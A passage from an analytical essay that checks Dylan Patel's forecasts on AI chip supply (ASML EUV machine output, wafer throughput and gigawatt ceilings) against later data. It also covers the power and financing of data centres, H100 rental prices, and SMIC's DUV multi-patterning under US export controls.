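| AI gets half of the machines' time | 104 |

The ceiling on AI chips in 2030 depends most on AI's share of EUV machines and on how many wafers each machine processes an hour. ASML's future output matters less, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will have been delivered by 2028.

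Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is a third of the speed ASML advertises. In April, ASML (2026) said it had raised its main model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, and that the next model would reach 260. It expects to reach 330 by 2031 with the 1,000-watt light source.

Advertised speeds are based on a standard dose of light, but a fab often uses more to get clean edges on the finest patterns. ASML's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a higher dose slows a machine. A machine spends 15.7 seconds on each wafer at 230 wafers an hour and would spend 10.9 at 330. If the whole difference comes from doubling the light source's power from 500 to 1,000 watts, exposure takes 9.5 seconds at 500 watts and everything else takes 6.2. Doubling the dose at 500 watts would then increase exposure to 19 seconds and reduce output to about 143 wafers an hour.

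The same machine would need more than four times the standard dose to get down to 75. But many machines in fabs are older and slower, and every fab loses some time to test wafers, repeated exposures and waiting. So 75 may be a fair average for machines in early 2026, but it is probably too low for 2030. Patel said he was leaving out speed improvements for simplicity.

With those improvements, chipmakers expected to add about 30 percent more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 from about the same number of new machines, according to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. ASML (2026) said in July that many are mainly software, so the customer barely has to stop the machine. An upgrade that made 600 machines 10 percent faster would add as much capacity as 60 new ones, which is nearly ASML's entire output for 2026.

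The number of wafers per gigawatt is just as uncertain. Patel's estimate of 55,000 already looked high given how many Rubins fit on a wafer, and if it is too high, the machines could support many more gigawatts. But newer processes tend to need more EUV passes, and memory makers are using EUV for more layers with each generation of DRAM, so each machine would support fewer gigawatts.

Installation and production delays lower the ceiling a little. A machine delivered in December 2030 can't add to that year's chip supply, because the customer has to install it first, and its first wafers then take several more months to become working chips in a data centre. The number of machines at the end of 2029 is therefore a better guide to how many chips can enter use in 2030.

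AI's share of EUV capacity depends on what other buyers can afford. At 3.4 machines per gigawatt, Patel's forecast of 30, 50 and 70 gigawatts of new AI capacity would fully occupy about 100 machines in 2026, 170 in 2027 and 240 in 2028. AI's share of the machines available at the start of each year would rise from 37 percent to 50 and then 56. AI can therefore keep growing for a while by taking capacity from phones and PCs, but by 2028 it would be using more than half of the machines.

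More efficient chips don't raise this ceiling, because it is measured in gigawatts of power, not in computing. If Nvidia halved the power of a Rubin without changing its speed, the chips made with the same EUV machines would draw half as many gigawatts but do just as much computing. If it made the chip twice as fast on the same silicon and power, the gigawatts would stay the same and computing would double.

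Several of these changes are likely to happen together. In a pessimistic case, 605 machines each process 75 wafers an hour, as Patel assumes, AI gets half of their time, and both leading-edge wafers and DRAM need the larger number of passes in the table. That supports about 63 gigawatts a year, less than Patel expects the world to add in 2028. In an optimistic case, 645 machines each process 115 wafers an hour, AI gets three quarters of their time, and each gigawatt takes half as many 3 nm wafers, which supports about 300 gigawatts a year. An intermediate case, with 645 machines, 95 wafers an hour, 65 percent of the time for AI and 2.3 million passes per gigawatt, supports about 137 gigawatts a year.

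OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Patel called this completely compatible with his ceiling of 200 gigawatts, because it would take only a quarter of that, but it would take 38 percent if the ceiling were 137. Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. Demand from all four would total 256 gigawatts a year, which chip supply could meet only in the optimistic case.

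### ASML's plans and Patel's forecast

Patel told Dwarkesh that even very aggressive growth would bring ASML's output only slightly above 100 EUV machines a year by 2030. Neither ASML nor its suppliers had tried to expand quickly, he said, and expansion would take a long time once they did.

| Year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML, April 2026 | ASML, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 70 | at least 60 | about 65 |
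| 2027 | about 80 | at least 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | – | – | about 110, under study |
| 2030 | slightly over 100 | – | – |

The July figures come from ASML (2026), which said it would raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and was investigating another 30 percent increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* also calculates that this would mean 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Patel's figures were slightly too high for 2026 and slightly too low for 2027. If ASML goes ahead with the 2028 increase, it will pass his end-of-decade figure about two years early.

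Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in July that both increases would come from better use of existing clean rooms, without new ones, according to StatementDog. Dassen said ASML did not yet have orders for 110 machines but was preparing for them because customers had signalled strong demand. Patel's description of a supply chain that waits too long to expand no longer fits ASML very well, though it was fair for 2025.

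The machines are also getting faster. Dassen said that ASML plans to ship 30 percent more machines in 2027 than in 2026, and that these would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines because ASML is dropping its slowest model. The average machine shipped in 2027 would therefore be about 12 percent faster than the average one shipped in 2026.

Customers have raised their plans even faster. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that by October, ASML expected demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028. Some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. Fouquet said ASML was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028. In September, the company began building a second major campus in Eindhoven, which could add capacity towards the end of the decade if Zeiss and the other suppliers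 keep up.

So Patel was too pessimistic about how many machines ASML could make, but right that chipmakers would want more than they could get. The shortage also arrived earlier than his forecast might suggest. In January, ASML itself expected 2026 sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, but by October it expected €44 billion to €45 billion.

### High-NA machines

ASML already sells a more advanced EUV machine, called High-NA. It uses the same 13.5 nm light, but larger mirrors gather a wider cone of it. This raises the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of the cone's width, from 0.33 to 0.55 and narrows the finest line from about 12 nm to 7 nm. Patterns that now take three EUV masks could take one, and ASML says customers have talked of cutting the processing steps for such a pattern from about 100 to 10.

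Suppose a future chip needs 25 passes on standard EUV machines, including three for each of two layers. Printing each of those two layers in a single High-NA pass could free almost a quarter of the time on standard machines. The gain would be much smaller for a 3 nm chip, because most of its EUV layers need only one pass.

High-NA has a drawback for large AI chips. Its optics shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so one exposure covers only 26 by 16.5 mm, half the usual area. A die as large as Rubin's would need two exposures that meet exactly in the middle, unless the designer split it into smaller dies.

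Intel now uses High-NA machines to make some of its Core Ultra processors on 18A, StatementDog reports. TSMC has called the machines too expensive. Fouquet replied that once they were as reliable as standard machines, using them would cost less than repeated exposures on standard ones, and noted that buyers had the same doubts about EUV in 2018 and 2019. In October 2025 ASML expected larger High-NA shipments only from about 2028, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). High-NA machines would then have little time to affect chips that start work in 2030, especially if TSMC waits. Building them also takes mirrors from Zeiss and space in ASML's clean rooms, which uses some of the capacity needed for standard machines.

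### Particle accelerators and X-rays

A particle accelerator could replace the tin droplets. In a free-electron laser, the accelerator speeds electrons up to nearly the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets that push them from side to side. The electrons give off light as they turn, and its wavelength can be tuned to 13.5 nm. One accelerator could supply a dozen or more lithography machines with stronger light than tin gives. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department agreed to provide up to $150 million to xLight, an American start-up that wants to build one and connect it to an ASML machine by 2028.

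Each doubling of the light adds less output, however. On the rough estimate above, ASML's step from 500 to 1,000 watts raises output by 43 percent, from 230 wafers an hour to 330. Doubling the light again would raise it by only 28 percent, to about 420, because the machine would still need about six seconds per wafer for everything except exposure. The mirrors and photoresist would also have to withstand the extra power. Accelerators could make scarce machines more productive but couldn't replace them, because each machine would still need ASML's stages and Zeiss's mirrors.

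X-ray lithography might let chipmakers do without ASML's machines. X-rays have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, so they can in principle print very fine lines in one exposure. IBM worked on the method in the 1980s and 1990s and built a ring-shaped accelerator for it in New York State. X-rays are very hard to focus, so IBM held the mask just above the wafer and printed the pattern at the same size as on the mask. The mask had to be as detailed as the chip, on a membrane so thin that it easily bent out of shape. The pattern on an EUV mask is four times as large as the printed one, which makes errors in the mask much less serious.

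Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, revived the idea in October 2025. It uses a particle accelerator to make the X-rays, and has shown test patterns about as fine as those of a High-NA machine. It plans to make chips in its own fabs from 2028. But test patterns don't show that a machine can align 70 layers or print hundreds of wafers a day with few defects. ASML needed more than ten years to get from prototypes to mass production, with the world's three largest chipmakers helping to pay. Substrate would also have to develop a complete manufacturing process, and companies with far more experience have failed to do that. It is very unlikely to contribute much by 2030.

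### Making DRAM without EUV

A more practical way to free EUV machines is to print more layers with DUV. Memory makers could do this most easily, since Micron made its advanced DRAM without EUV until 2025. DRAM accounts for about 41 percent of the EUV passes in Patel's calculation. If memory makers stopped using EUV, each gigawatt would need only 1.18 million passes, and his ceiling would rise from 207 gigawatts a year to 350.

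Memory makers are moving in the opposite direction because one EUV pass can replace several DUV passes, which saves money and space in the fab, and they are short of finished clean rooms as well as machines. Going back to DUV would also require many more immersion machines. ASML plans to increase production of these from 130 in 2026 to about 170 in 2027 and is considering about 220 for 2028, but its October warning about unmet demand covered its planned supply as a whole. Memory makers are therefore more likely to keep DUV for a few layers that they had meant to move to EUV than to give up EUV altogether. If that saved one EUV pass per DRAM wafer, the ceiling would rise by about 9 percent, roughly as much as it would from ASML's plan to make 110 EUV machines a year from 2028.

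## Powering and paying for a one-gigawatt data centre

A gigawatt of chips earns no revenue until it has a building and a power supply, and someone has to pay for all of this in advance. Patel said in 2026 that power would not hold back AI in the United States. In 2024 he had been equally confident that funding would not hold it back.

### What a gigawatt costs to build and to rent

Patel's construction cost of $50 billion matches the figure that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in Berlin in October 2026, as reported in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The newsletter's own range is $43 billion to $57 billion.

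Dwarkesh said a year's rent for a gigawatt is $10 billion to $13 billion, and Patel used $10 billion. H100 prices give a similar result. A gigawatt runs about 770,000 H100s at 1,300 watts each, which provide 6.7 billion hours of computing a year. Patel puts the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour, or $9.4 billion a year for all of them. Renting them out at $2 an hour would bring in $13.5 billion.

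Huang, however, spoke of $40 billion a year in revenue from the same gigawatt. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the gap to contract length. Several of its examples are neoclouds, young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The last column shows how long the rent would take to cover $50 billion, ignoring running costs.

| Customer's commitment | Example | Rent per gigawatt per year | Years to cover $50 billion |
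|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | IREN to Microsoft | $9.7 billion | 5.2 |
| Five years | Nscale, average | $13.5 billion | 3.7 |
| Five years | IREN to Nvidia | $18.2–18.7 billion | 2.7 |
| Three years | IREN, recent contracts | over $20 billion | under 2.5 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX to Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) | $22–50 billion | 1–2.3 |
| Three to six months | CoreWeave | about $40 billion | 1.3 |

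Dwarkesh's range fits the cheaper five-year contracts, and Huang's figure fits deals of a few months. Builders still like the long contracts because banks lend against them. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a neocloud with a customer signed for five years can borrow for the same term and usually earns more than 10 percent a year on the project.

AI companies pay this rent out of revenue. In March 2026 Patel expected Anthropic to add about $60 billion of annual revenue over the next ten months. At Anthropic's reported margins, earning that revenue would take $40 billion of computing, or four gigawatts. Each gigawatt would therefore support about $15 billion of annual revenue, which would cover a rent of $10 billion but not $40 billion.

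Cloud companies also pay for some capacity years before it comes online. The four largest planned about $600 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. Dwarkesh pointed out that this would rent nearly 50 gigawatts for a year, but Patel expected only about 20 gigawatts of new capacity in America that year. Part of the money was for later years. Google's $180 billion, for example, included deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and construction of data centres for 2027.

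### Why the price of electricity hardly matters

In 2024 Patel divided the lifetime cost of an H100 into roughly 80 percent for the servers, 10 percent for the building and a little under 10 percent for electricity. Suppose an H100 and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts, cooling and losses add a quarter, and electricity costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour:

1.3 × 1.25 × $0.06 = $0.0975 an hour

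Electricity accounts for 7 percent of the H100's cost of $1.40 an hour. If the price of electricity doubled, the H100 would cost about $1.50 an hour, the figure Patel gave in 2026.

Owners want to keep the chips running because of the other $1.30. Dwarkesh asked in 2024 whether a data centre could run on cheap solar power during the day and stop at night. If it stood idle for eight hours a day, the owner would have to spread that $1.30 over two thirds as many hours, which would raise it to $1.95, and even free electricity would save far less than the extra 65 cents.

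On the same assumptions, a gigawatt of servers uses about $660 million of electricity a year. Opening one month late loses $830 million in rent, even if rent is only $10 billion a year, so developers will pay a lot for power that arrives sooner. Combined-cycle gas plants, the most efficient kind, use the exhaust heat of one turbine to drive another and cost about $1,500 per kilowatt. Patel says a data centre can afford $3,500 per kilowatt. For 1.5 gigawatts of generating capacity, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $3 billion, which is less than four months' rent.

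### Turbines, transformers and electricians

A gigawatt of servers needs about 1.5 gigawatts of generating capacity, including cooling, losses and a 20 percent reserve. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi, make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants. Dwarkesh recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that they could produce 60 gigawatts of turbines a year. That would support 40 gigawatts of servers if AI companies got every turbine. Patel expects the world to add 50 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2027.

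These turbines are already scarce. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had more than 80 gigawatts on order or reserved, about four years of output at the rate it planned to reach in 2026. Patel says some buyers who saw the shortage coming reserved turbines early and now charge a premium for them. Elon Musk told Dwarkesh that the wait for one kind of turbine blade ran past 2030.

Patel argues that data centres can accept inefficient power generation. They can use adapted aircraft engines, truck and ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Nebius, a neocloud, runs ship engines at a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey. Patel's firm tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment and has counted hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centres. He expects about half of the capacity added towards the end of the decade to be "behind the meter", meaning it supplies the data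 centre directly rather than through the public grid.

He also sees room on the grid. Utilities build for the hottest afternoons of the year, so a lot of capacity is idle the rest of the time. If batteries or small backup plants covered those peaks, he said, data centres could use 20 percent of the American grid, or about 200 gigawatts. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, found room for 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back for 0.25 percent of the time, and 126 gigawatts if they cut back for 1 percent.

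Even if the grid has 200 gigawatts of idle capacity, data centres can use it up only once, whereas Patel's upper limit on chip supply is 200 gigawatts' worth a year. The idle capacity could meet the industry's needs for the next few years, but growth at that pace after 2030 would require new power plants.

Connecting to the grid also takes time. The utility has to work out whether its lines can carry the extra load, and often has to strengthen them and build a substation. The substation needs large transformers, which lower the transmission line's voltage to a level a building can use. In 2025 the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a transformer at 128 weeks, nearly two and a half years. Patel said in 2024 that American demand for power had been flat for so long that the transformer makers had declined. He thought they might produce 50 percent more in the first year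 of a boom and three times as much the year after.

Patel was most concerned about labour, which he called a "humongous constraint". Dwarkesh recalled that about 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, at its busiest. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take over 400,000 people. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, though many of the Abilene workers had other trades. If each Abilene worker cost $200,000 a year for two years, the crew would cost $2 billion, about 3 percent of the price of the site. A developer could therefore easily double wages, but training an electrician takes more than a few months. Patel expects factories in Asia to take over much of the work by shipping whole rows of servers with the wiring and cooling already installed.

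### How Memphis and Abilene got their power

In 2024 Musk's company xAI wanted 100,000 H100s running within months, but no data centre that size was free, so it took over an idle appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, close to a gas pipeline and a gigawatt gas plant. The grid could not supply enough power at first. According to Patel, xAI drew what it could from the grid and added Tesla batteries and 14 mobile generators of the kind usually trucked to natural disasters. He put the cost of the cluster at $4 billion to $5 billion.

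The generators led to a legal fight. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 gas turbines at the site, when xAI had no air permit for any of them. The company maintained that temporary turbines didn't need one. That July the county gave it a permit for 15. xAI put much of the generation for its next data centres across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Patel guessed that Musk would choose Texas if he could start again.

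The developer Crusoe started building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, in a region with plenty of wind power. The first buildings were running by September 2025. Crusoe arranged a large grid connection and built an on-site gas plant of about 360 megawatts, so it did not have to rely on either alone. Other developers in Texas took over Bitcoin mines, which already had power. Patel said in 2024 that one of these conversions had 300 megawatts of generation but would deliver only 180 to 200 to the chips because its cooling was wasteful. The big cloud companies would get over 270 megawatts to their chips from the same supply.

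### The case against Patel's confidence

Patel's cost figures show that developers can afford expensive power, but many projects have had trouble getting county permits. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the next three months. Residents complain about noise, water, air pollution and electricity bills.

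The complaint about bills has some basis. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions that set what power plants are paid to be available in a future year. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $333 for the year starting in June 2027, mainly because of data centres. Even at that price, PJM ended up 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. An increase that data centres can ignore is a problem for voters who pay household bills. When technology shares fell in November 2026, Reuters reported that investors were worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

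Patel replied that America is big, data centres need little land, and the Trump administration had made air permits much easier to get. If one county refuses, he said, a developer can go to an empty part of Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico and house its workers there for a few months. He also mentioned faster growth in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India, although more than 70 percent of AI data centres were still in the United States.

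This is a good answer for a single site but a weaker one for the whole industry, because the remote sites all compete for the same turbines, transformers and electricians. Patel himself said in the same interview that CoreWeave, Oracle, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had data centres running late. By December, CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) was describing a fear that chipmakers would soon deliver more chips than data centres could install. Patel is probably right that power is easier to expand than chip production over five years, but power could well be the tighter limit over one or two years, which is as far ahead as most investors look.

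### Data centres in orbit

Musk proposes avoiding permits on Earth by putting the chips in space, where solar panels get sunlight almost all the time. Patel expects this to make sense eventually, perhaps after 2035, but not this decade.

His main objection is that the delay in getting chips into space would cost more than free sunlight would save. Sunlight would save a one-gigawatt data centre about $3.3 billion of electricity over five years, at the prices used above. But the operator would have to test the chips on the ground, take them apart, launch them and start them again. If that takes six months, the operator loses a tenth of the chips' five-year life, or $5 billion in rent, before paying for the rockets and satellites.

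Repairs are another problem, because technicians have to reseat or replace many new Blackwell chips. Musk says chips rarely fail after an initial period. Patel answered that the initial testing causes the delay, and that the optical parts connecting the chips fail even more often than the chips. On Earth, technicians can unplug those parts and clean them.

Chips on different satellites would also have to exchange data. Dwarkesh said that Starlink satellites communicate at 100 gigabits a second. An H100 typically has a 400-gigabit connection to the rest of its cluster, so a rack of 72 chips at that speed would need 288 Starlink links, and newer chips need more. A satellite that held a whole cluster would not need these links, but it would be enormous.

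Heat is part of the reason, because a satellite can lose it only by radiation. A flat radiator at 60°C that gives off heat from both sides sheds about 1,250 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt data centre would need 0.8 square kilometres of radiator, plus nearly three square kilometres of solar panels. Dwarkesh pointed out that a hotter radiator sheds much more heat, since radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, but Patel said the chips can't run any hotter. On Earth, engineers can push more power through each square millimetre of chip and cool it with more elaborate plumbing. Patel thought that doubling the power might add 20 percent to performance, a gain that is valuable when wafers are scarce and that would be hard to match in orbit.

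Above all, a data centre in space needs the same scarce chips as one in Texas. Patel's argument would weaken if chips began piling up for lack of powered buildings, because a six-month delay wastes no computing time if the chips would have sat in a warehouse anyway. Even then, the owner could try cheaper options first, such as ship engines or a site in Malaysia.

### H100 rents from 2023 to late 2026

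SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives past prices as ranges that cover the middle half of deals. The margins below use the midpoint of each range and Patel's cost of $1.40 an hour.

| Period | H100 rent per hour, one-year contract | Midpoint | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | 54% |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 | 50% |
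| Third quarter of 2024 | $2.15–2.45 | $2.30 | 39% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 | 30% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | 28% |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | 18% |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | 21% |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | 40% |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | 42% |

Patel said in 2026 that a rent of $2 gives a margin of 35 percent or slightly more, then gave the same margin for $1.90. At a cost of $1.40, those rents give margins of 30 and 26 percent, and a 35 percent margin requires a rent of $2.15. He had heard of AI labs paying up to $2.40 on contracts of two or three years, which gives a margin of 42 percent. In 2024, Patel had said that the cost of capital raises the $1.40 to about $1.70. At that higher cost, rents of $2 and $2.40 give margins of only 15 and 29 percent, and a company that signed at the midpoint of the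 October 2025 range made nothing.

Other measures show that rents stayed high after April. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a price of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a median advertised price of $3.53. By 28 November, an implied rental price had reached $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). None of these is a one-year contract price, so they can't simply be added to the table.

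Compute rents fell for a year after Patel said in October 2024 that the "cost of compute is going to continue to tank." They then rose by about 40 percent in six months, and in late 2026 a buyer paid more for a four-year-old chip design than a buyer had paid for it two years earlier.

SemiAnalysis gives two main reasons. AI agents and image and video generators used far more computing than the market expected. When memory prices soared in January, server makers also raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies postponed new clusters. By March, customers could hardly find an H100 to rent for any length of time, and some were renewing contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

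The cost of producing computing continued to fall, but the chips' owners kept nearly all of the saving. On SemiAnalysis's estimates, a B200 outside a 72-chip rack costs $1.95 an hour to own and run, and it performs five times as many 4-bit operations as an H100 performs 8-bit operations in the same time. EconoTimes gives the B200's rent in late November as $9.52 an hour, which would be a margin of about 80 percent. Per operation, that rent is only about an eighth lower than the H100's $2.15 in October 2024.

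The price of using AI models, by contrast, has fallen sharply. Patel pointed out in 2024 that the price of GPT-4's output had fallen from about $120 per million tokens to $10. The average price of a token fell by 39 percent in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Better models and software get more tokens from the same chip, so tokens can become cheaper even as chips become more expensive.

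### How long an H100 lasts

The owner of a GPU spreads the chip's cost over the years they expect to rent it out. Patel calculated his $1.40 figure using five years. The investor Michael Burry argued that three or fewer would be more honest, because each new generation makes the last one obsolete. If servers account for 80 percent of the $1.40, a three-year life raises the total to about $2.15. At that cost, every one-year contract signed at the midpoint between late 2024 and January 2026 would have lost money.

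Patel said an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Chips are scarce, so what a customer can earn with an H100 sets its price. GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so the same chip now produces more and better tokens. Burry could have been right, Patel said, if Nvidia could make unlimited Blackwells. An H100 would then be worth about $1 an hour in 2026, and perhaps $0.70 once Rubins were plentiful.

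That was an exaggeration if he meant the rent, which was about $3.05 in early 2023 and $2.35 in March 2026. But the oldest H100s have passed Burry's three years and still rent for well over their cost. Those rents depend on the shortage, though, which showed signs of easing by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that start-ups were quietly trying to sublet machines they had rented. Parekh's (2026) *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* describes how SpaceX, which now runs the Memphis and Southaven sites, cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11 after Anthropic handed back chips. Parekh adds that new American limits on Chinese customers could free more chips for others.

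The price indexes had not started to fall by early December. CFi.CN cites three of them as broadly steady, and one shows the B200's rent rising from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months. So SpaceX's reduced price was still above the market, and its cut looks more like a correction than a collapse. CFi.CN also says that a cloud company can recover the cost of its chips in about nine months at these rents. That can't include the building, because at $50 billion per gigawatt, each Blackwell's share of the total is around $90,000. Recovering that would take 14 months at $8.92 an hour, before running costs.

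### Did revenue matter?

Patel said in 2024 that near-term revenue didn't matter, and one difference from the dot-com bubble supported him. That bubble ran largely on borrowed money, whereas the AI boom was "not debt financed yet", he said, and the companies paying for it were the most profitable in history. He thought private investors had put in $55 billion to $60 billion that year, against about $150 billion a year in the dot-com bubble, which left plenty of room to grow. Jon replied that the boom could not last unless money came in somewhere. He said that after the optical fibre bubble burst around 2002, investment in optical technology had not recovered for two decades.

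GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many users, some of whom asked for the previous model back. Jon had said a disappointing GPT-5 would make the whole plan void, but investment went up. OpenAI's fundraising was slower than Patel predicted. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and announced a $40 billion round the following March, short of the $50 billion to $100 billion he expected. It passed his range in early 2026, when it announced $110 billion.

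Jon's worry nearly came true in the second half of 2025, when OpenAI signed far more contracts for computing than it could pay for. Patel recalled that suppliers refused to sign new ones for four months, and that shares of Oracle and CoreWeave fell because investors doubted their biggest customer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more careful because he did not want to risk bankruptcy. Then demand for Anthropic's models rose sharply, and it had to pay higher prices for whatever capacity was left. Patel thought OpenAI's gamble had worked out better, although he expected both companies to end 2026 with roughly five or six gigawatts of capacity.

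Revenue then grew faster than almost anyone had forecast. SemiAnalysis says Anthropic's annual rate went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about three months later. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Jon had said AI needed to become a business on the scale of the smartphone. Apple sells about $200 billion of iPhones a year, so the two companies were about halfway to that scale.

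Patel was therefore right that investors would pay for about two years of building before the sales came. It is impossible to know whether they would have kept paying without the sales, but OpenAI's four bad months suggest that they would not.

By autumn 2026 his point about debt no longer held. The Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. Reuters, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. That is about half of the $600 billion in capital expenditure that the four largest had planned for 2026, or about 30 percent of Deloitte's higher estimate of $1 trillion. The Bank also called AI financing "circular". Nvidia, for example, has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support cloud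 companies that buy its chips, according to CFi.CN. If those companies fail, Nvidia will lose customers and also have to make good on its guarantees.

Investors were already nervous. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record, and an index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. EconoTimes reports that monthly growth in customers' spending on AI models also slowed, from 40 percent in October to 8 percent in November. Growth of 8 percent a month would still multiply spending by two and a half in a year, so one such month does not prove there is a bubble, but it would be a problem for companies that had planned on much faster growth.

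Lenders can slow construction long before sales fall. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that CoreWeave pays 7 percent interest on nearly all of its debt because customers with top credit ratings back it. Buyers of its ordinary bonds, which fund the next data centres, now want 15 to 16 percent. Repaying $50 billion in equal instalments over five years costs $12.2 billion a year at 7 percent and $14.9 billion at 15 percent. The extra $2.7 billion is about four times what a one-gigawatt data centre would lose if its electricity price doubled. At 15 percent, even the top of Dwarkesh's $10 billion to $13 billion in rent would not cover the repayments.

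## Huawei and SMIC under export controls

China has plenty of electricity for large data centres. Patel said in 2024 that it could build a gigawatt site in about six months, and he thought outsiders might not notice, because a single Chinese aluminium smelter already uses about five gigawatts. But China is short of chips, because US rules keep out Nvidia's best accelerators and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine there. The main domestic substitute is Huawei's Ascend series. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Ascend dies using only DUV machines.

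### Printing a 7 nm chip with DUV

On a 7 nm chip, the finest metal wires repeat about every 40 nm, so each wire and each gap is about 20 nm wide. The best DUV machines print lines and gaps that are each about 40 nm wide. A fab can make a printed line narrower by adjusting the exposure or the etch, but it can't fit more lines into one exposure.

The simplest form of multi-patterning splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints every second wire, 80 nm apart, and etches the pattern into a hard film on the wafer. It then coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, prints the other wires in between and etches again. If the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, each new wire has a gap of 17 nm on one side and 23 nm on the other. The narrow gap slows the signals, and a slightly larger error can cause a short circuit.

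Transistor fins are even closer together, about 30 nm apart, so fabs make them another way. They print a row of temporary ridges, coat everything with a thin film, etch the film away except on the sides of the ridges, and then remove the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin walls. Repeating the process with those walls as the new ridges gives four lines for each printed one, so ridges 120 nm apart produce lines 30 nm apart. Because the lines all come from one exposure, they can't be misaligned with each other, but any unevenness in the film changes their spacing. The method produces only long parallel lines, so the fab needs more masks to cut them into pieces.

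A fab that exposes a layer three times also has to etch, clean and measure it more often, so it finishes fewer wafers with the same equipment, and each wafer takes longer. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for a similar chip at TSMC, though multi-patterning can't explain all of that difference.

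Extra steps also lower the yield. Suppose multi-patterning adds 300 steps to a 1,000-step process. If each step succeeds 99.978 percent of the time, the yield falls from 80 to 75 percent. If each step succeeds 99.91 percent of the time, the yield falls from 40 to 31 percent. A fab with a less reliable process therefore loses much more.

TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, well enough to supply Apple, so multi-patterning alone can't explain SMIC's poor yields. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues also blame an immature process, the export controls and the large size of Ascend dies.

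The handicap grows as features shrink. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used to make Rubin. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Taiwanese report that N+3's density is similar to that of TSMC's 6 nm process. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20 percent denser than N+3. SMIC could shrink features further with DUV, but each wafer would need still more exposures.

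### US controls from 2022 to November 2026

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the United States first restricted chips, then the machines that make them, and then the parts for those machines. The table draws on timelines from Caixin Global (2025) and on The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) for the changes up to 2024.

| Date | Change |
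|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts the fastest AI chips and the machines for advanced fabs, and bars Americans from helping such fabs |
| July and September 2023 | Japan and then the Netherlands start to restrict advanced chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | The US blocks the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to meet the 2022 limits |
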